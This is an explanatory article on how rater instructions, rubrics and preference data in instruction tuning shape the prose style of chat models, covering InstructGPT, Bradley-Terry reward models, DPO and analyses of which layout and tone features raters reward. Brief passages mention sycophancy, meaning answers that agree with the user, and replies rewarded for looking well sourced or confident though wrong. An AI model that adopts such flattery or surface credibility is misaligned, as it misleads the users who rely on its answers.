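# Rubrics and Human Raters in Instruction Tuning: Whether Style Is Judged and How That Shapes Model Prose

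## How do human judgements become a model's way of writing?

Chat models such as ChatGPT start out as language models that only continue text. Instruction tuning then trains them to answer requests, and much of it relies on human judgement. Companies pay or invite people, called raters, to compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. They then train the model to produce answers like the ones the raters chose. These choices affect the accuracy and safety of the model's answers, and also their style, which includes length, layout, word choice, sentence patterns and tone.

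The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply says that they will be fine and should run through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer reply sympathises, calls the panic normal, suggests one quick practice run and a couple of main points to remember, and then says that they can rest. Both give nearly the same advice, which is to practise a little and then go to bed. A rater who picks the warmer reply may have liked the sympathy, the tip about main points, or just the greater length, but the training data record only her choice and not her reason for it.

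### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, some dated news items and what looks like leftover text from a web page. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which has been through instruction tuning, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

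*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) set out what became the standard method for using human judgements to shape how a model writes. It describes InstructGPT, a retrained GPT-3, and remains the best public example of the whole process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and used their work in two ways to train the model.

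The contractors began by writing demonstrations, example answers for the model to imitate. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written. In this stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict each demonstration token by token, so it learns the writer's style as well as the facts. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens on the contractors' own prompts and 39 on prompts from customers. Many of the prompts called for short answers, but imitating these demonstrations is still unlikely to have made later chat models long-winded.

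The contractors also ranked model answers by quality, comparing between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split every ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yielded 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yielded 36. It used these pairs to train a reward model. This was a copy of the fine-tuned language model, in a small version with 6 billion parameters, modified to output a single score for the whole answer instead of predicting the next word.

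The last stage needed no raters. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much from the version that had learned from demonstrations. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although at this stage the contractors' judgements affect the language model only through the reward model, which also scores answers to kinds of prompt that the contractors never saw.

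The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The paper describes this result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, and makes no claim about human values in general.

### Turning choices into scores

A rater supplies an order and the reward model has to supply numbers. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls the backbone of reward modelling. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

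$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If 75 of 100 raters choose A, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1, and the reward gap that reproduces those odds is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If 90 choose A, the gap is ln 9, about 2.2.

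Training finds such gaps by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to reduce a penalty. For each comparison the penalty is −ln σ(*r* of the winner − *r* of the loser), which is small when the model scored the winner well above the loser and large when it had them the wrong way round. In the 75–25 split, a reward model that scores A and B equally has a penalty of 0.69 per vote. If it scores A higher by 1.1, the penalty is 0.29 for each vote that went to A and 1.39 for each that went to B. The average is then 0.56, the lowest that any gap can give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

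The formula assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a reward has no meaning by itself, and OpenAI shifted its scale until the demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate both assumptions. The approximation is still useful. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose judgements they had learned from, which is about how often two of those contractors agreed.

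There is a shorter route from comparisons to a chat model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, takes the reward of an answer to be

$$\hat{r} = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets how strongly training holds the one to the other. (The full reward has a further term that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's.) With this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, training can adjust the language model directly: each step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the loser, and the push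 is strongest on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters DPO did as well as PPO or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue, with much less machinery. It learns from the same comparisons, though, and so from the same missing information.

### What the comparison leaves out

A preference comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model can use any feature of the text that helps predict the winner.

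Suppose raters care only about accuracy and always choose the more accurate answer. Suppose also that 60% of the accurate answers contain a bulleted list, compared with 40% of the inaccurate ones. Among pairs in which only one answer has a list, the answer with the list will win 69% of the time. A reward model that could detect only bullets would predict these choices best by giving them a bonus of about 0.8, even though the raters don't care about bullets. If the model could also judge accuracy perfectly, the bonus would vanish, because the list would add nothing to the prediction. But accuracy is much harder to detect from the text than bullets are, so a real reward model is likely to rely on bullets somewhat.

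A feature of style can thus earn reward because raters like it, or because it often appears with something else they like. The model's prose may look the same in both cases, but the remedy would differ. For example, if raters were already ignoring bullets, giving them better instructions would do little to change how often the model uses them.

The strength of a rater's preference can also be lost. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but reduced the marks to a win or loss before training. A slight preference for the warmer answer then counted as much as a strong one. The winner is also only the better of the answers shown, and both may be poor or wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward an answer for its confidence when the answer is mistaken.

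The same reward gap can result from different patterns of preference among raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the reasons for rater disagreement in existing preference datasets and found that style was one of them. People wanted different amounts of detail and numbers of examples, as a matter of taste more than of content. Suppose that the warm reply about the presentation takes 75% of the votes. Every rater might lean mildly towards warmth, or three quarters might always want it and the rest always reject it. Bradley–Terry training assigns the same reward gap of 1.1 in both cases, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous either-or choices do not, in general, reveal the difference. Two styles of answer would serve the divided raters better, but a single reward model pushes the chat model towards one.

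In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert compares how two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model explain reinforcement learning from human feedback. The version trained only on demonstrations writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The version further trained with DPO writes an introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, even though the developers used a variant of DPO that corrects for length. Lambert judges the information in both to be similar. The comparison covers only one prompt and does not show which people or programs supplied the preferences. If nobody intended the training to make the model write in lists, the lists are a stylistic artefact.

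### Rubrics, for people and for models

One way to supply the missing reasons is to write them down before anyone scores the answers. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, such as correctness, completeness or clarity. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with the single unexplained number that a reward model gives. The word "rubric" has two uses that are easy to confuse.

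A rubric lists what human raters should check. InstructGPT's contractors used one with a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and eleven yes-or-no boxes for faults and features such as invented facts, violent content or moral judgements. No box covered length or layout, though a few lines in the separate written instructions dealt with style. The boxes were used to describe and evaluate answers, while the reward model was trained only on the contractors' rankings of those answers.

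Some rubrics are written for a language model that judges responses in place of a human rater. Rafailov and colleagues already mention work in which a text rubric guided a model's labels. Such rubrics are now often specific to one prompt, and another model may write them. Lambert's *Lecture 7* reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules include listing exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period. Its softer principles ask for clear, well-organised communication and engaging language that stimulates curiosity. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest scoring scheme, in which the judge passes or fails each criterion and the reward is the fraction passed. Rubrics like the curator example make style an explicit target, but only partly, because the model judge still decides what counts as "engaging".

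Language models have taken over much of the judging since 2022, and cost explains a good deal of the shift. Lambert roughly estimates that a human preference costs between $1 and more than $10 per prompt, while a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Model feedback became the default, and rubric scoring spread from late 2024 as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. Leading companies still collect human comparisons and treat them as a competitive asset. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while model feedback is less noisy but more systematically biased.

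According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its current fine-tuning uses ideal responses from humans or existing models, and reinforcement learning then combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. A rater's judgement is thus one input among several, and outsiders seldom learn how they are combined. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the data was collected.

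## Are raters told to judge style?

Developers mostly tell raters little about style. Some published instructions leave it out, some mention it as part of being helpful, and a few give it a separate score. This choice affects how well researchers can later explain a model's prose. If raters score length separately, for example, researchers can check whether longer answers won more often. If length is one of several things that make an answer helpful, its effect is hard to separate from the others. If the instructions don't mention length, raters decide for themselves whether it counts.

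### Clear language and no rambling

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are the best-known set, and Lambert cites them as the popular example of such documents. OpenAI told raters to check that each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task, and OpenAI gave six examples. Two of them concern how an answer reads. It should use clear language, and it should not be overly long, ramble or repeat information from the question. The other four are about understanding the request. The answer should address the question the user meant to ask, ask for clarification if the instruction is too confusing, not assume that "football" means the American game, and not invent context.

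Tone comes up briefly under harmlessness, where the examples include treating people with kindness and respect and avoiding abusive language. The excerpt in OpenAI's paper doesn't cover headings, lists, bold type, warmth or how confident an answer should sound. The limited style advice favours short, plain prose, so a rater who followed it closely would mark down a padded answer.

Much of the excerpt deals with conflicts between the three criteria. For most tasks, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. Since clear writing counts towards helpfulness, a very clear answer with a small mistake could rightly be rated above a muddled answer with none. OpenAI told raters to decide borderline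 cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task.

That question may affect how raters judge tone more than any of the listed examples. The two replies to the person panicking about a presentation are both truthful, harmless and clearly worded. The example about length slightly favours the blunt reply, while imagining a customer assistant probably favours the warm one, because people expect courtesy from customer service. OpenAI did not explain how to weigh the example against the question, and the excerpt ends with an instruction to use their best judgement.

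These rules come from the final evaluation of the models. For the training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. It also revised the instructions during the project as it worked out what it wanted to measure. If the earlier versions defined helpfulness the same way, clear language and reasonable length were part of the top criterion in the comparisons that trained the reward model. In that case, a well-written answer with a mistake was more likely to win during training than in the final evaluation.

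None of the eleven yes-or-no boxes on the raters' form was for style itself, but two could involve it. Raters marked whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant and whether it satisfied a constraint in the user's instruction. About a quarter of the prompts used for the reward model contained an explicit constraint. Some constraints are about style. For example, OpenAI's sample prompts include requests to make a very formal text more light-hearted and to summarise a text for a second-grade student. Raters can't tell whether an answer followed these instructions without judging how it is written. When a user asks who built the Statue of Liberty without specifying a length, the rater has to decide whether one sentence is better than three paragraphs.

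All nineteen raters who answered a survey about the work agreed that it was clear from the instructions what they were supposed to do. But clear instructions can still leave most judgments about style to the raters' taste.

### Summaries that should sound like the original

Two years earlier OpenAI had named style outright. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared short summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and OpenAI gave them six questions to consider:

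- Is the summary a good representation of the post?
- Is it clear and reader-friendly?
- Is it accurate?
- Does it serve the same purpose as the post?
- Is it short and to the point?
- Is it in the same style as the post?

OpenAI told raters to give more weight to the questions near the top, so style counted least. Clarity came second, above accuracy, although OpenAI said there were no fixed rules for trade-offs between them.

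In this list, "style" means matching the style of the original post. One post is by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. A summary in the same style should sound like her, and a rater can check that by reading the post. A chat model's answer usually has no original to match, which may be why the question about style does not reappear in the InstructGPT excerpt. Clarity and brevity do reappear, as examples of helpfulness.

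When OpenAI wanted scores instead of choices, raters marked each summary from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, using descriptions of what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7. Coherence is the closest of these to style. A coherent summary is easy to understand and free of English errors, and OpenAI told raters that being understandable mattered more than being grammatical. The rule for accuracy was much firmer, since a single statement that was not in the post, however small, limited the mark to 5. The overall mark could reflect anything else the rater felt was important, so a rater could lower it because of a summary's tone, and the scores would not include that reason.

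For news articles, OpenAI changed its instructions to ask raters to put less emphasis on fluidity. The reference summaries in that dataset had started out as bullet points, so their sentences did not flow well, and OpenAI did not want raters to penalise them for this. A developer who foresaw that raters would react to length or lists in chat answers could tell them to discount those features too.

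Raters learned from more than the written list. OpenAI told them they would learn to balance the criteria through practice and feedback. New raters worked through a shared set of comparisons, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Afterwards it answered their questions in a shared chat room, in office hours and sometimes in video calls. Raters could have picked up a researcher's taste in prose in any of these ways, even if it didn't appear in the instructions.

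These conversations seem to have increased agreement. OpenAI's researchers, who set the task and knew the criteria as well as anyone, also did many of the comparisons. Without discussion, even they agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. On cases they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time, though those cases may not have been typical, and people who have talked something over may give way to each other.

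Later projects borrowed from these instructions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gave the same guidelines to the people who wrote summaries and the people who compared them. The criteria were coverage, accuracy and coherence, and a coherent summary was defined as one that would not be confusing or ambiguous to someone who had not read the passage. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) reused the 2020 descriptions of coherence, accuracy and coverage for its own raters. It also adapted OpenAI's opening question to conversations, telling raters that a good dialogue is, roughly speaking, both helpful and harmless.

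Google's instructions to raters in *LaMDA* (2022) put bad writing under the question of whether a reply made sense. This was the first question raters answered about each chatbot reply in a conversation, and they judged the reply on its own instead of choosing between two. Google told them to use their common sense and to fail the reply if anything seemed off, whether it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, so a badly phrased reply and a false one could get the same mark. Other raters applied a separate set of safety rules, which covered some aspects of tone. For example, the rules excluded gratuitous profanity and content without reasonable sensitivity towards a death or a disaster.

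### Whatever the rater finds helpful

Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. For one dataset, they asked for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

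Although the researchers told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. The researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. A web address makes a reply look well sourced, and a rater who doesn't click on it can judge only by that appearance.

Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" open because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. Good style fits that description, since most readers can tell which of two paragraphs they prefer, but few could write a rule that would pick the same one every time. The researchers also hoped that a large, varied set of loosely supervised judgements would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set. The drawback is that the developer can't say afterwards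 what the raters were judging.

Anthropic chose its regular crowdworkers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their dialogues with the model, not by whether their judgments matched anyone else's. The researchers supposed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its replies.

When the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In OpenAI's summarisation project, raters and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI's more detailed criteria may explain the difference, but OpenAI also trained its raters and dismissed those who performed worst, and two short summaries of the same post may be easier to compare than two turns in an open-ended conversation. The agreement figures alone aren't enough to separate these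 explanations.

Lambert (2023) made the rater's own preference the criterion in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a short document he wrote for a project at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. He defined the more helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters moved a slider from 1 (answer A is much better) to 8 (answer B is much better). Raters who wanted to call a tie had to choose either 4, a slight preference for A, or 5, a slight preference for B.

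Lambert based the document partly on InstructGPT's instructions but left out their advice about clear language and overly long answers. Its only guidance on form is to look for complete answers with no words cut off. It also warns against answers that only promise to do the task and answers that turn into an invented conversation between a human and an AI. It doesn't mention tone or length, so two raters with opposite preferences about length could disagree on every pair while both following the instructions.

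LMArena gives its voters no criteria. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, or declare a tie. They aren't told to ignore an answer's length or layout, or to check whether it is true.

Instructions can also direct raters' attention without mentioning style. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how raters evaluated the chatbot Sparrow. Before choosing the reply they preferred, they had to mark whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence shown with it supported it. If a reply came without evidence, they marked whether evidence could support it. In a separate task, raters received a specific rule, such as not making assumptions about the user, and tried to get Sparrow to break it. A rater who has just checked a reply against its evidence may be less likely to choose it for its style, but the final choice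 is still a single preference that the rater can base on anything.

The form of the question can change the result even when the wording stays the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 720 items from Anthropic's dataset to 33 people on a graduate computer science course. They asked about the "quality" of the replies and deliberately did not explain what that meant. Each person judged the same items in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or neither.

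Raters agreed with each other about equally well in the two formats, so the experiment does not support the common belief that comparisons produce cleaner data than ratings. But the preference implied by a person's two ratings matched that person's direct choice in only 60% of cases. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, and in about 12% of cases the preference was reversed. Some mismatches may have occurred because people don't always repeat their own judgements. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may also measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. They did not test whether style was one of those aspects, but their results make it risky to assume that raters apply the same standard when choosing between two answers as when rating each one separately.

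### Separate scores for style

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which includes what Lambert describes as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models, raters score verbosity and complexity separately from helpfulness. Researchers can compare these scores to see whether the answers raters found more helpful were also wordier. A high verbosity score is neither good nor bad in itself.

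Another approach is to treat style as something that can be right or wrong. Mercor, which supplies people to produce and judge training data, recommends this in its customer guide, *Writing great instructions*. It advises customers to give annotators a style guide that covers formatting, formality, humour and enthusiasm, with examples of good and bad writing. Mercor's reason is that the model "does pick up the stylistic preferences people introduce" when they rank answers and write examples.

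The guide includes a sample project in which annotators write both prompts and answers for a general chatbot. The answers should have a clear beginning, middle and end, and a polite, professional tone with little humour and not too much enthusiasm. One bad example explains photosynthesis in a single lower-case sentence as how plants make food from sunlight, which is correct and would be enough for many people. The good example adds chlorophyll, carbon dioxide, glucose and oxygen. Another bad example tells a stressed user to chill out and not worry, because they will be fine. This resembles the blunt reply to the panicking presenter, but the corresponding good example is not much like the warm reply, because it recommends exercise, meditation and time management without expressing any sympathy.

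The style guide comes with a rubric for grading the annotators' work. Five of the rubric's nine components are about the writing: spelling and grammar, clarity, conciseness, formatting, and style or tone. Reviewers mark each component as perfect or as having minor or major errors. Omitting the Oxford comma or using British spelling is a minor error, while being overly verbose is a major one. The guidance on length is not entirely consistent. According to the list of dos and don'ts, annotators should write detailed, thoughtful responses and avoid short, unhelpful ones, but the answers to common questions call for a balance between thoroughness and brevity.

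All of this applies to demonstrations. The companion document for ranking the model's own answers, Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, has no criterion for style. Raters rank by helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness. OpenAI also put helpfulness first when it collected InstructGPT's training data. Raters must also explain each ranking in writing. If the developer keeps and uses these explanations, they could preserve some of the reasons that a bare comparison loses, including reasons of style.

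The ranking guidelines may still affect length through the prompts. Mercor tells raters who write their own prompts to avoid yes-or-no questions and keep the prompts open-ended to encourage detailed responses. Raters will then tend to compare two fairly long answers. These comparisons will contain little evidence about when a single sentence would do, even if every rater would prefer one for a simple question.

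If real projects resemble these samples, people get detailed guidance on style when they write demonstrations and almost none when they compare answers. There is no public evidence of how many projects resemble them. Mercor published the documents itself, so their origin is not in doubt, but they are templates rather than instructions from a customer's project. At least one part looks unfinished, because the good and bad examples in the style guide's section on language are identical.

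### The instructions that remain private

Instructions used in practice are likely to be longer than most published ones. Lambert describes the documents that a developer and a data company agree on as intricate, with extensive details, corner cases and priorities. The first weeks of a contract are for calibration, when the developer can still narrow its goals and change its methods. Default contract terms often prohibit the developer from releasing the results openly. Lambert considers collecting good preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

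Outsiders usually can't check whether a company tells its current raters to prefer shorter answers, mark down unnecessary lists or reward a friendly tone. Even when a company publishes its instructions, they may not be the ones raters followed for a particular judgement, because instructions change. Mercor advises its customers to number each version and record which one applied to each task. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT includes an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluation, so readers can't check it against the wording raters followed when they made the training comparisons.

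More detailed instructions might not remove every unwanted habit. Lambert points out that many biases, such as favoring answers that agree with the user, come from the raters themselves and often fall outside the criteria developers think to provide. OpenAI could tell its raters to overlook the stilted sentences in news summaries only because it already knew about them.

The table lists the public instructions by year.

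| Project | Year | Form of judgement | What raters learn about style |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Comparison of two summaries; separate marks from 1 to 7 | Named: last of six criteria, matching the style of the post; clarity and brevity are also on the list |
| OpenAI, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 2021 | Comparison of summaries | Part of coherence: not confusing or ambiguous |
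| Google, *LaMDA* | 2022 | Ratings of single replies | Part of making sense: a confusing reply fails |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | Mark from 1 to 7, eleven yes-or-no boxes, then a ranking | Part of helpfulness: clear language, not overly long or rambling |
| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Choice between two replies, with strength of preference | Left to raters, who decide what "helpful" means |
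| Sparrow, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | 2022 | Three-way comparison after questions about each reply | The preliminary questions cover plausibility and evidence |
| Hugging Face, Lambert | 2023 | Slider from 1 to 8 between two answers | No mention of tone or length |
| LMArena | 2023 onwards | Vote between two anonymous answers, or a tie | No criteria of any kind |
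| NVIDIA, HelpSteer series | 2023 onwards | Separate scores for several qualities | Own scales for verbosity and complexity |
| Mercor, sample rubric for written answers | Undated | Perfect, minor errors or major errors on nine components | Own grades for clarity, conciseness, formatting and tone |
| Mercor, sample ranking guidelines | Undated | Ranking with written reasons | No mention among the ranking criteria |
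| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | Rating from 1 to 5; separately, a choice between two replies | Left to raters, who decide what "quality" means |

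## Which features of style do raters reward?

Raters tend to reward headings and lists, and to mark down answers that hedge instead of answering. The tone they prefer depends much more on the setting. Slang and jokes win votes on Reddit but lose them in some other datasets. Since most instructions leave style to the rater, the evidence comes mainly from raters' choices.

Researchers used to study raters' choices by picking a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and checking whether answers with more of it won more often. That approach can't find a preference nobody suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) built a method that doesn't require choosing features in advance. They applied it to seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

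### Finding features nobody listed

Movva and colleagues first used an OpenAI model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text. Similar texts get similar embeddings. The researchers then subtracted answer B's numbers from answer A's to represent how the two answers differ.

Nobody can read 1,536 numbers, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a few reusable parts:

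$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

Here *e* is an embedding, each *d* is a direction that the network learned from the whole dataset, and *z* is the amount of that direction in one pair. There are 32 directions, called features, but the network can use only about four per pair on average, and sets *z* to zero for the rest. This restriction pushes each feature towards one recognisable kind of difference. If a feature stood for emoji, a positive *z* would mean that A has more emoji than B, and a negative *z* would mean that it has fewer.

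To name each feature, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked it to describe the difference in a phrase. They did this five times with different examples. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer fitted each description better. The researchers kept the description that best matched the feature's values, and dropped features for which no description matched reliably.

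Only then did they look at what raters had chosen. For each feature they fitted

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where ℓ is the difference in word count, β and γ are the weights of the feature and of length, and α is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a reward gap made up of one feature and length. Length has to be there because longer answers win more often in many datasets. Long answers also tend to have more headings, which would otherwise get credit for the extra words.

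The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate. An effect of +19 points means that answer A's predicted chance of winning is 19 points higher when A has more of the feature than when answer B does. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, this means the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other about 40.5%, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.4. An effect of −48 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 26% of the time, equivalent to a reward gap of about −1.0.

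The 32 features predict raters' choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. On LMArena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but they achieved only 30% on HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The features therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF.

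Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (*Inverse Constitutional AI*, 2024) had already tried to describe preference data without starting from a list of features. They showed a language model one pair of answers at a time, with the rater's choice, and asked for principles that would explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer. They grouped similar principles, kept one from each group, and tested how well a model could predict the raters' choices from each one. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten results of each method on five datasets and found that 43 of their 50 features predicted choices significantly, against 28 of the 50 principles. The older method also missed the preference for Markdown on LMArena. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but they also found that each method identified some preferences the other missed.

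### Layout, tone and hedging

The datasets differ in who made the choices and what they chose between. LMArena's voters ask whatever they like. PRISM's raters talked to 21 different models, often about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. Community Alignment's raters chose among four answers by a single model. The Reddit data consist of comments written by people, not models, and the comment counted as the winner has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, so the results apply to prompts that leave some room for taste.

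| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose without an outline or letter template | −35 | 10% |
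| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | A generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | No mention of being an AI | +8 | 15% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Layout has some of the largest effects. On LMArena, an answer with headings, lists and bold type has an advantage over a plainer one of the same length. LMArena's style correction aims to remove this kind of effect from its rankings. On Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of a list hurts an answer more than any other feature the researchers found there. Across the datasets, structured answers tend to beat prose, and direct answers tend to beat those that digress.

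Raters' preferences about tone differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues compared datasets on the same set of features, using GPT-5 mini to mark which answer showed more of each feature in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers who mix these datasets, as many do, train the reward model on conflicting preferences about jokes.

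PRISM's raters rewarded some kinds of neutrality and penalized others. A neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language gained 9 points, but an informational tone that kept personal opinions out lost 8. Answers that asserted definite opinions also lost 8 points, and answers that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14. The researchers conclude that these raters wanted a model to engage with the subject in a balanced way, which an instruction to "be neutral" would not have captured.

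The effect of uncertainty in HH-RLHF is harder to interpret because the feature combines an uncertain tone with a failure to answer. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap will reject a reply that only expresses doubt, but may still welcome an honest "probably" in a useful one. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether instead of learning to answer when it can. A reward model may also exaggerate a modest preference, so the trained model's habit may be stronger than the raters' preference.

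### Answers have to differ before anyone can choose

If a developer shows raters a thousand pairs of answers and every answer is a list, the raters' choices cannot show whether people prefer lists to paragraphs. Movva and colleagues call a feature that varies between the paired answers a measurable preference, and they call it an expressed preference if it also predicts which answers raters choose. The sparse autoencoder finds measurable preferences without using any choices, so a developer can check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate it.

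The style differences that raters can judge depend on how the answers were generated, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both projects told raters to start conversations guided by their own values. PRISM drew its answers from many models, with settings that encourage variety, and the answers in a pair mostly differ in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values. Those answers differ mainly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel, and their style is fairly constant. The large penalty for paragraphs on Community Alignment therefore comes from the about 16% of pairs in which the layout happened to differ.

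None of the 24 features that the researchers could name in HH-RLHF concerns headings, lists or bold type. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have had strong views on layout in 2022, but their choices provide little evidence of those views. If a model trained mainly on such data later fills its answers with bullet points, that formatting probably has another source.

### Lists for most people, paragraphs for some

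An average effect can hide disagreement among raters. Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, and many raters made enough choices for Movva and colleagues to estimate each one's taste. They fitted the same formula as before but gave each rater a separate weight for the feature, and assumed these weights follow a bell curve. A wide curve means raters differ a lot in how they respond to the feature.

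Raters disagreed about layout more than about anything else. Their weights for paragraphs over lists had an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and the model estimates that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. The next most divisive feature, with a standard deviation of 0.22, was whether a letter or other draft that the user requested should come as prose or as an outline or template. Preferences about lists also varied with the raters' age, gender and level of education.

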